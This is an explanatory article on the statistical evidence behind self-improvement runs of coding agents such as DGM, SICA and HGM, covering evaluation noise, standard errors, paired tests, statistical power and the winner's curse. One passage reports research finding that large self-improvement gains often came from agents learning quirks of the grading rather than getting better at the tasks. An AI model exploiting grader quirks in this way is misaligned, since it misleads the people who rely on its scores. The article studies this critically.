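# Statistical evidence from self-improvement runs of AI agents

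## What is a self-improvement run, and what does its curve plot?

A self-improving AI agent is a program that edits its own code to get better at some kind of task, which in most current examples is writing software. The program consists of a large language model and a scaffold, which many papers from 2026 call a "harness". The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model, together with prompts and tools such as a command line, that turns the model's text into actions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improving the model, which changes its internal parameters, from improving the scaffold, which leaves the model unchanged. The experiments below all rewrite the scaffold around a fixed model.

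In a self-improvement experiment, a program makes a modified copy of an agent, tests the copy on a benchmark (a fixed set of automatically graded tasks), records the score and moves on to another modification. One complete experiment, from the starting agent to the last version, is called a search run. Researchers plot the scores against the number of modifications, and the line usually climbs. The line matters to anyone forecasting how far AI systems can improve themselves, but its meaning depends on the rule for choosing which versions to keep and on how much testing each point is based on.

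### The loop

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the system that much later work uses as a reference point. The system, DGM, is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a real coding agent, so DGM makes the change first and then measures whether it helped.

The search starts from one deliberately simple agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Its language model is frozen, meaning that nothing in the search alters the model's parameters. In the main experiment that model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in 2024. The search lasts 80 iterations, and each iteration produces one new agent:

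1. The program draws a parent at random from the archive, the stored collection of earlier agent versions, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one improvement to the agent and words it like a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code. The result is a candidate, a newly proposed agent version.
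4. The candidate attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
5. If the candidate's code runs and it can still edit a codebase, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the program discards it.

The odds in step 1 follow a formula. If α is an agent's score as a fraction and n is its number of working children, DGM draws the agent with probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

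A childless agent with a score of 50% has a weight of 0.5. A childless agent at 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the search picks it roughly a tenth as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as the weaker agent's. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of becoming a parent. Because α is a measured score, an agent that got lucky on its test also tends to get more descendants.

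The entry test in step 5 is lenient. A candidate does not have to beat its parent or any other agent, so the archive contains agents of very different quality. Even so, only 51.3% of the agents that DGM generated on its main benchmark could still edit code.

In step 2, the prompt to o1 includes the failure log, the task's hidden tests and their results. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the edits by hand and saw no sign of agents memorising answers. Still, information from the benchmark influences the code at every iteration. The tasks therefore form a search set, meaning benchmark tasks whose results guide which versions the search keeps or changes. Held-out tasks are those whose results never influence the search.

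The design is meant to make gains compound, since an agent that codes better should also be better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to DGM, points out that DGM cannot modify its handwritten diagnosis step, which limits how far gains can compound. The newer system can edit that step, but the paper says its results, from fixed benchmarks and frozen models, do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

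Other systems run the same loop under different rules. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system that chooses the parent greedily. The best agent so far, judged on a mix of score, cost and speed, always makes the next change. That agent is the incumbent, the current version that the search compares with each candidate. A false promotion occurs when a candidate replaces the incumbent without truly performing better.

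*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes HGM, a system that pools the passes and failures of each agent and all its descendants, and favours parents with a high combined pass rate. HGM also assigns tests one task at a time, so it can shift attempts from a weak candidate to other agents after a few failures.

### The benchmarks and the staged test

DGM's main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a GitHub issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and edits the code without seeing the tests used for grading. The edited code must pass some tests that failed before the developers' fix and others that already passed before it.

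The word "Verified" refers to a screening described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Ninety-three software developers checked 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and the process removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead because, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

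The second benchmark, Polyglot, has 225 hard exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model normally gets two attempts and sees the test results after a failed first one. Zhang and colleagues allow only one attempt, with no feedback. They measure pass@1, the probability that an agent solves a task in one attempt, averaged over tasks.

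Each DGM candidate attempts at most 200 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks. It starts with 10, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. It attempts another 140 only if it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents in the archive. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold as a rule of thumb after seeing how noisy their preliminary runs were.

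On Polyglot, a candidate that solves over 40% of the first 10 tasks moves to a larger set. The paper's main text puts that set at 50 tasks, but its appendix lists 50 in addition to the first 10, for a total of 60. The curve plots scores out of 50, because the reported 14.0% and 38.0% equal 7 and 19 tasks out of 50, and neither is a whole number of tasks out of 60.

Staging saves money but makes the curve harder to interpret. One point on a DGM curve may summarise 10 attempts and an adjacent point 200. The stages also draw on different projects. The 60-task set covers only the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, although Zhang and colleagues based it on a subset meant to represent the whole benchmark. The further 140 tasks include some from the astronomy library Astropy and many more from Django, but none from Sphinx. Nine of the benchmark's 12 projects never appear. A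 candidate's score can therefore shift between stages simply because the mix of tasks has changed.

### What a search run costs

Each attempt at a task takes many calls to a commercial language model. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks at $350, or nearly $6 per attempt. A search run on SWE-bench cost them about $22,000 and took about two weeks. If half of the 80 candidates reached the 60-task stage, that stage alone cost about $14,000, so testing was probably most of the expense.

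*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) states that testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N attempts, and that a cleverer allocation distributes the attempts differently but does not remove the expense. Repeating the experiment multiplies the expense by the number of search runs. At DGM's prices, $22,000 buys about 3,800 attempts even if all of it goes to testing, which is enough to test 80 candidates once on 47 tasks each. Splitting the same money across three search runs of 80 candidates would leave about 16 tasks per candidate.

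An evaluation pass is one attempt by one agent at every task in a set. A single pass over all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would cost about $2,900, and one pass for each of 80 candidate agents would cost about $233,000.

So researchers cut back on tasks and on repetition. They cut repetition most because extra candidates and extra tasks help the search find a better agent, whereas a second search run mainly helps people judge how far to trust the first. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues report repeats of DGM only for Polyglot, where 60 tasks with the cheaper model o3-mini cost $5.

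Costs differ considerably between systems. Robeyns and colleagues paid about $7,000 for a search run of 15 iterations, while Wang and colleagues, using cheaper models, spent about $5,000 on results for HGM and both of its rivals. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) identifies testing as the main runtime bottleneck. It uses a language model to compare candidates in pairs, so that the search can continue while the slower benchmark results come in.

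Some experiments repeat the run for each setting. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports ten independent search runs of 15 iterations for each setting on each task. A separate program scores the saved result of every iteration on held-out data.

### Three lines from one search

Zhang and colleagues draw three different lines from the same SWE-bench search. All of them rise overall, for partly different reasons.

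The lowest line is the average score of every agent in the archive. Only agents that can still edit code enter the archive, so the average leaves out the broken candidates, nearly half of the total, and doesn't show how often a self-edit goes wrong. It also changes slowly, because the weak agents from the first iterations stay in the archive to the end. Readers can learn little from it about the best agent, but a single lucky score can't move it far.

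The best-so-far curve runs above it and shows the highest score that any agent has reached up to each iteration, so this curve can never fall. Even if all 80 edits did nothing, the measured scores would scatter around the starting value, and the highest of them would slowly rise as more came in. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true ability of the version that got it, an effect called the winner's curse.

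A flat stretch of a best-so-far curve is also ambiguous. The search may have reached a plateau, where the agent's true ability has stopped rising. It may have reached the ceiling, the highest score the benchmark allows, because the remaining tasks are broken or too hard for the fixed model. Or the agent may still be improving but not yet have beaten an earlier lucky score.

The remaining line follows the lineage of the final best agent, from the starting version through each ancestor. It can fall, and DGM's does at iterations 4 and 56. Zhang and colleagues take the two dips as evidence for keeping weaker agents in the archive, since the best agent descended from them. That may be right, although a child can also score below its parent by chance without being any worse. The larger problem is that the line can be drawn only after the best agent is known, so it ends at the top score by construction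 and leaves out every branch that didn't lead to that agent.

Readers can plot a different line using the *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository, which contains the plotting scripts and links to the complete model logs from the experiments.

### Three sources of chance

Every point on these lines is an estimate. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a later system of the same family, defines the quantity that the scores estimate. Let r(a, τ) be 1 if agent a solves task τ and 0 if it fails. The agent's true performance is then the expected result on a task from the population D of tasks that matter:

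$$U(a)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\,[\,r(a,\tau)\,].$$

A benchmark score estimates this expectation by averaging dozens or hundreds of ones and zeros. Chance affects the result in three places.

The score depends partly on which tasks are chosen. In OpenAI's difficulty ratings, 196 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes, and 45 would take more than an hour. A set of 50 may contain more or fewer of the hard problems, and the same agent's score will change accordingly.

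Another source of chance is how each attempt went. A language model picks its words partly at random, and DGM ran its models at a temperature of 1.0, which keeps this randomness. The same agent can therefore solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluation noise is the resulting variation in an unchanged agent's measured score. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to chance. It can include both the effect of which tasks were drawn and the variation between attempts, if the calculation allows for both.

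The path of the search also depends on chance. DGM picks parents at random, and the model that diagnoses failures and the model that edits the code both sample their output. An early edit that happens to work can lead to many descendants, while a bad implementation of the same idea might have led to few or none. Search variance is the variation in the final result between search runs that start from the same agent with the same settings.

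Running more attempts at the same tasks averages out the luck of single attempts but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. Using more tasks reduces both kinds of error. Neither measures variation in the search path, which requires running the whole search again.

The headline results on SWE-bench Verified look like this:

| System | Starting agent | Best agent | Tasks behind the score | Search runs | Reported by |
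|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 20.0% | 50.0% | 200 | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| SICA | 17% | 53% | 50 | 1 | Robeyns and colleagues |
| HGM | 53.2% | 61.4% | 500 | 1 | Wang and colleagues |

These gains are not a sound basis for ranking the three systems. DGM and SICA relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas HGM used the newer GPT-5-mini and began with an agent that already solved more than half of the tasks. The percentages also don't show how many additional tasks each system solved. SICA's 36 points amount to about 18 tasks, HGM's 8.2 points to 41, and DGM's 30 points to 60. HGM's budget of 8,000 single attempts would cover the 500 tasks only 16 times, so most of the agents in a large archive can have been tested on only a fraction of them. Each system's score also comes from the same tasks that guided its search.

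## How much does a score change when the agent does not?

If an agent scores 48% and its modified copy scores 52%, the copy may be better, or it may be equally good and have had easier tasks or luckier attempts. On a set of 50 tasks, the gap is only two tasks. Judging it requires knowing how far scores typically move by chance. A short calculation can estimate this, and several groups have checked the estimate by repeatedly testing unchanged agents.

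### The standard error of a score

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of n tasks, drawn at random from a large population of similar tasks. Let p be its probability of solving a randomly drawn task. Each result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the average squared result is also p, so the variance of one result is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root:

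$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{random tasks}}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an agent with p = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Tasks | Standard error | Range containing about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36% to 64% |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 37% to 63% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 43% to 57% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 46% to 54% |

Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks. The success rate p matters less, since the standard error at p = 0.2, where DGM started, is only a fifth smaller than at p = 0.5.

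Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score, but warns that the formula for it assumes independent tasks. The true error can be much larger when questions come in related groups. Miller found it three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. SWE-bench tasks are also grouped, by software project, so the standard errors in the table are probably too small for anyone who wants to generalise from DGM's Django and Sphinx tasks to other software.

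A search run, however, usually tests its agents on the same tasks each time. The choice of tasks then no longer adds to the variation between passes, and only the luck of each attempt remains. Let p_i be the agent's probability of solving task i. The result on that task has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and the standard error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{same tasks}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

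This figure is never larger than the random-task figure, as an identity in Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes clear. If p is the average of the p_i, then

$$p(1-p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-p)^2.$$

The left side is the total variance of a single result. On the right, the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) comes from the randomness of attempts, and the sum of squared differences comes from some tasks being harder than others. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest would score exactly 50% every time on the same set, but its score would vary from one random set to another. If an agent instead had a 50% chance of solving each task, its score would vary as much on repeated runs of the same set as across random sets.

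The same-task standard error measures how much an agent's score would vary if it repeated the same tasks, so it is the one to use for judging whether a candidate really beats the incumbent on the search set. The random-task standard error measures how close the score is likely to be to the agent's performance on other tasks of this kind, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know. Wang criticises benchmark reports that give only the variation between repeated passes, because that leaves out the variation due to the choice of tasks.

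### Sixty thousand attempts by unchanged agents

The same-task figure depends on the p_i, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to estimate the figure by repeating the test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did this on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They tested each combination at the model's recommended temperature and at temperature 0, which gave twelve configurations. Ten evaluation passes per configuration came to 60,000 attempts.

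The table shows the mean score over the ten passes and the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a single pass's score from that mean. All figures are percentages of the 500 tasks.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
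| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Across configurations, the gap between the best and worst of ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored 21.4% on one pass and 26.4% on another with nothing changed. The median standard deviation was about 1.5 points. Ten passes are only enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about a quarter of its value, so the differences in standard deviation between configurations may be due to chance.

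These numbers fit the formulas. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies an average p_i(1 − p_i) of about 0.11. For an agent that solves 35% of tasks, the total variance of a single result, p(1 − p), is about 0.23. So roughly half of that variance comes from chance differences between attempts at the same task, and the rest from differences in difficulty between tasks.

At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which in theory makes its output repeatable. In practice, the standard deviations at temperature 0 were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and none was lower than at the recommended temperature. (The paper's abstract puts them above 1.5 points, which is true of only some configurations.) Bjarnason and colleagues point to rounding in the model's arithmetic, which varies with the hardware and with how the server groups requests.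 Lowering the temperature also changes the agent. The score of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, a much larger change than the noise the lower temperature was meant to remove.

Two attempts at the same task usually diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0, in attempts thousands of tokens long. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a trivial difference in wording can lead to a different command, output and plan.

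In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B ran with the same agent code and had to make Django's Paginator class iterable. The two attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and the other searched the whole directory. The attempt that searched one file put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, while the other produced a correct fix.

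### Smaller task sets

Few search runs can test each candidate on 500 tasks. If a smaller set of n tasks has a similar mix of reliable and unreliable tasks, the same-task standard error is larger by a factor of the square root of 500/n. The typical 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes 2.4 points on 200 tasks, 4.3 on 60 and 4.7 on 50. A single score on 60 tasks can therefore easily be 4 points away from the agent's average score on those same tasks.

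This extrapolation is fairly accurate on other benchmarks. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the unmodified starting agents of their self-improvement experiments eight times each, on 97 customer-service tasks for a bank and on 89 command-line tasks. Scaling from SWE-bench predicts a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for sets of this size. The measured standard deviations for the four agents were 2.3, 3.1, 4.3 and 4.8 points.

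A still smaller set shows where the variation comes from. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran one unchanged agent five times on 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. Of the 32 resulting test points, the agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time. The other 16 gave mixed results:

| Passes out of five | Test points |
|---|---|
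| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

These counts give an average p_i(1 − p_i) of about 0.13, after a small correction for having only five attempts per point. The same-task standard error is then about 6.3 percentage points on 32 test points, close to the 5.9 predicted by scaling from SWE-bench. Podivilov and colleagues call their benchmark stable because its overall quality index, which averages the pass rate with five scores from language-model judges, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the pass rate, the kind of score that self-improvement curves usually plot, was the largest source of the index's variance, at 60.5%.

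It is not unusual for half of the test points to be unstable. In the SWE-bench data, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so it solved about 37% of tasks in some attempts and failed them in others.

The scaling rule applies to pass/fail grading, and scores on other benchmarks can vary less. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, measured a standard deviation of 2.3 points on 48 travel-planning tasks, about half of what the rule predicts. Their benchmark gives partial credit, and partial-credit scores usually vary less than pass/fail scores. They also saw the average score of an unchanged configuration drift by up to 5 points between nights. Because of this drift, which neither formula covers, they compared agents within the same night wherever they could.

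### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A search run has to compare agents, and the difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If two agents near 50% attempt separate random sets of 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points. If both attempt the same 60 tasks, the difficulty of the tasks shifts both scores in the same direction, so much of the error cancels in a paired comparison, which subtracts the results task by task.

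For pass/fail tasks, the subtraction is simple. Tasks that both agents solve or both fail contribute nothing. Let d be the share of tasks on which the agents disagree, and let δ be the difference between their scores. Each task contributes +1, 0 or −1, the average square of these values is d, and the variance is d − δ². For small differences the δ² hardly matters, so

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

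If d = 0.2 and there are 60 tasks, the agents disagree on 12 tasks and the standard error is 5.8 points. If the candidate wins seven of the 12 and the incumbent wins five, the candidate scores 3.3 points higher, but a fair coin gives seven or more heads in 12 tosses 39% of the time. To be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the candidate's lead would have to be 13 points, which means winning ten of the 12.

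A disagreement rate of 0.2 between a candidate and its parent is not by itself evidence that the edit did anything, because an unchanged agent that takes the test twice disagrees with itself about that often. Two attempts at task i by the same agent give different results with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). With the average p_i(1 − p_i) of 0.11 from SWE-bench Verified, this comes to about 22% of tasks. The AgentLens counts give 26%. Wang compared submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), which corresponds to d = 0.25 for agents that solve half of the tasks.

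Pairing removes the effect of task difficulty but not the random variation between attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with five tasks scored from 0 to 1. One configuration led another by 0.054 overall because it was ahead by 0.300 on a single task. After three repeats of each configuration, the overall difference was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero. The original gap had come from one unusually low score for the configuration that had trailed.

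The two agents must also run under the same conditions, including the version of the code, the permitted tools and the time limit. Staged testing also limits pairing, because if one DGM candidate stopped after 60 tasks and another went on to 200, the paired comparison can use only the 60 tasks both attempted.

### How many tasks does a 3-point step need?

An experiment can fail to detect a real improvement as well as mistake luck for one. Power is the probability of detecting an improvement that is really there. By convention, researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks this takes. With one attempt per agent per task, it comes to

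$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With d = 0.2 and a true improvement of 3 points, n is 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.0009, or about 1,740 tasks, while SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Miller's example of a 3-point difference needs only 969 questions, but it assumes that repeated attempts at a question get the same score, which is not true of a coding agent.

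Turned around, the formula gives the smallest true improvement that a single paired test would usually detect:

| Shared tasks | Standard error of the difference | Improvement detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 points | about 18 points |
| 60 | 5.8 points | about 16 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points | about 9 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | about 6 points |

On 50 tasks, a single pass cannot even record a 3-point difference, because each task is worth 2 points.

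Repeating the passes helps if the question is only whether the candidate is better on these particular tasks. Precision then depends on the total number of attempts. Each agent needs about 1,740, or four passes over 500 tasks, nine over 200 or 29 over 60. Bjarnason and colleagues reach similar numbers from their measured standard deviations. They calculate that, on all 500 tasks, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine passes per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

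If two agents are closely related, repeating attempts on the same tasks may also remove much of the uncertainty about how they would compare on new tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point. The choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much standard error to the difference in their scores as the randomness of attempts did. The same may be true of a parent agent and its child, although an edit that helps with only one kind of task would make the choice of tasks matter more.

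Checking a single 3-point step would take 29 passes over 60 tasks for each of two agents. At DGM's prices, that would cost about $20,000, nearly as much as the whole search run.

### Do large gains make the noise irrelevant?

No plausible amount of noise could produce the whole of DGM's 30-point gain. If we treat the first and last scores as independent results on 200 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the gain is more than six standard errors. SICA's gain of 36 points on 50 tasks is about four standard errors. The winner's curse inflates the best score somewhat, but by far less than 30 points. A scaffold could also quite plausibly make this much difference. In the table of repeated passes above, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% of tasks in R2E-Gym and 63.5% in nano-agent at the same temperature.

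In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about large gains in general. In their repeated tests, the standard deviation of an unchanged agent's score was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on three benchmarks and up to 4.5 on a fourth. Reported gains of 10 to 40 points are well above that, but this shows only that the score really changed. When Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains, they found that many came from learning a quirk of the grading, such as a required answer format. Standard errors could not have revealed this, because the higher scores were repeatable. After they repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

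The objection fails for individual steps. DGM gained 30 points over 80 iterations, or about 0.4 points per iteration. Even if only ten of the edits mattered and each added 3 points, one test on 200 tasks would usually fail to detect any given one. Over 13 rounds, Tian and colleagues' search raised a small model's score from 15.6% to 29.2%. It accepted an edit in ten of those rounds, for an average gain of about 1.4 points per accepted edit. They tested every version four times and treated differences of less than 3.5 points as noise, so their measurements are much stronger evidence for the total gain than for the gain from a typical edit.

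To predict an agent's future scores, a forecaster usually needs to know whether progress is speeding up or levelling off, as well as the total gain. Suppose an agent scores 20% at the start, 40% halfway and 50% at the end, with one pass over the same 200 tasks each time. The gain appears to have slowed from 20 points to 10. An error in the middle score counts twice, since it raises one gain and lowers the other, so the standard error of the apparent slowdown is √6 times that of a single score, or about 5.8 points. The overall gain of 30 points is about nine times its standard error on these tasks, but the 10-point slowdown is only 1.7 times its own. Steady progress with an unusually lucky middle score could therefore have produced the same three scores.

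## How much of the best score is luck?

The standard errors above apply to an agent picked before testing. Researchers who run a search pick their agent afterwards, because of its score, so that score tends to be too high (the winner's curse) even if every candidate's score was a fair estimate when recorded. This bias is separate from the problem of later candidates adapting to the same tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that picking the best of several candidates would favour lucky ones even if every round used new tasks.

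### Forty equally good agents

Suppose a search produces 40 agents, about as many as survived DGM's search on SWE-bench, and none of the edits made any difference, so every agent has a true score of 40%. Each agent attempts 60 tasks once. Agent j's measured score is its true score plus an error, x_j = θ + ε_j. Since θ is the same for every agent, ranking the agents just ranks their errors. The chance that all 40 errors are negative is about one in a trillion, so the top score is practically certain to be too high.

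If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard error σ, the expected top score of n agents is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j x_j\right]=\theta+c_n\,\sigma,\qquad c_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz.$$

Here φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The integral averages z over the cases where one agent's error is z standard errors and the other n − 1 errors are lower. For 40 agents, c_n is 2.16.

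The size of the bias depends on which standard error applies. For repeated attempts at the same 60 tasks, the standard error was typically 4.3 points, so the best of the 40 agents should score about 49%, or 9 points too high. If each agent attempts its own random set of 60 tasks, the standard error at 40% is 6.3 points, so the expected top score is about 54%, or 14 points too high.

| Equally good agents | c_n | Excess, same 60 tasks | Excess, separate random sets |
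|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.6 points | 9.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.0 points | 11.8 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 9.3 points | 13.7 points |
| 80 | 2.43 | 10.4 points | 15.3 points |

Most of the excess from luck builds up while the number of agents is still small. Going from 40 agents to 80 adds only about a point to it, whereas using four times as many tasks halves it.

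Agents in a real search usually share their tasks, so their errors are not independent. An easy set of tasks raises all 40 scores together and doesn't help any one agent win. If the agents all find the same tasks hard, only the luck of single attempts separates them, and the expected excess is about 9 points even relative to their performance on new tasks. If they have different strengths, the set may happen to suit one of them, and the excess relative to new tasks will be more than 9 points. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) derive a version of the formula that allows for dependent errors. For a group of equally good leaders and N shared tasks, the excess is approximately δ/√N, where δ depends on how strongly the leaders' results on a single task vary together.

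### When some agents really are better

The assumption of equal ability is the more important one. Suppose the true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ_θ. The measured scores then spread more widely, and the expected luck in the top score is

$$c_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_\theta^2}}.$$

With 40 agents and 4.3 points of noise, the best score is about 13 points above the average if σ_θ is also 4.3, and half of that is luck. If σ_θ is 8.6, the best score is 21 points above the average and only about 4 of them are luck. If one agent is 20 points better than all the others, it wins almost every time and its score has hardly any bias. The winner's curse is therefore worst when a search has many candidates of nearly equal ability, which is likely once the easy improvements have been made.

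Some published gains are small enough for luck to matter. Wang and colleagues compared HGM with DGM and SICA on 60 SWE-bench tasks, allowing each system 800 attempts at individual tasks and starting from an agent that scored 40%. DGM's best agent reached 53.3% and HGM's reached 56.7%. With 800 attempts, at most 13 agents can have completed all 60 tasks. The best score among 13 equally good agents would be about 7 points too high, so luck could in principle account for about half of DGM's 13-point gain. HGM's larger experiment, on 500 tasks, could fully test at most 16 agents. The best score among 16 equally good agents would be only about 2.6 points too high, compared with a reported gain of 8.2 points.

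### What happened to DGM's best Polyglot agent

Zhang and colleagues later tested both the starting agent and the best agent from DGM's Polyglot experiment on the full benchmark, which allows a direct check of how much of the best score was luck.

| | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 search tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 points |
| Full benchmark, 225 tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 points |

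About a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark. The true loss is probably larger, because the full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks. If the best agent solved the same 19 search tasks in both tests, it solved 50 of the other 175 tasks, or 28.6%. Under the same assumption, the starting agent solved 14.3% of them. The gain on those 175 tasks would then be 14.3 points, which is 40% less than the apparent gain.

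Luck alone could explain the drop. On 50 tasks, the SWE-bench noise figures imply a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the best agent's drop of 7.3 points is about 1.6 standard errors. That is how far luck would be expected to raise the top score among ten equally good agents above their true score, and DGM generated 80 agents in this search. The starting agent's score did not drop, which also fits this explanation because that agent was not chosen for its score.

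The edits may also help more on these 50 tasks than on others, even without containing any of the solutions, because each edit was proposed in response to a failure on one of the 50.

A different mix of tasks is a weaker explanation. Zhang and colleagues drew the 50 exercises at random. The sample has ten exercises in Python and nine in Rust, where a proportional sample would have about eight and seven, and it has fewer in JavaScript and C++. About five of the 50 exercises would have to be in a different language to match the full benchmark's mix. Even if pass rates were 30 points higher in the over-represented languages, this would raise the score by only about 3 points. The exercises could still be easier than average within each language. The starting agent's nearly identical scores are only weak evidence against this, because a score of 7 out of 50 has a standard error of about 5 points.

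So the drop is about what luck would produce, but the published totals cannot rule out some fitting. Running the best agent on the same 50 tasks ten more times would help, because its average would then be accurate to about 1.5 points. An average near 31% would point to lucky attempts. An average near 38% would mean that the agent really is better on these tasks than on the rest, either because it was fitted to them or because they happen to be easier. Zhang and colleagues paid $5 for 60 attempts. At that rate the test would cost about $40, or somewhat more because improved agents tend to be more expensive to run.

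### Staged tests and retests

On SWE-bench, DGM's last stage of 140 tasks directs extra testing at the agents whose scores on the first 60 are most likely to be too high. But the final score pools all 200 results, so the lucky ones that earned the extra testing still count. If the first score was too high by b points on average and the new results are unbiased, the pooled score is too high by

$$\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}\;b.$$

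An excess of 9 points on the 60 old tasks leaves a bias of about 3 points once the 140 new tasks are included. Picking the highest of several pooled scores adds a little more, so DGM's 50.0% may be a few points too high. A better estimate would use only the 140 new tasks and compare the best agent's score on them with the starting agent's, because the two stages draw on different projects.

On Polyglot, the first ten tasks seem only to determine which agents take the main 50-task test, so luck on them doesn't raise an agent's score out of 50. (One exercise, the Python version of "dominoes", is on both lists.) But no later stage follows the main test, so nothing reduces the winner's curse in that score until someone tests the agent again.

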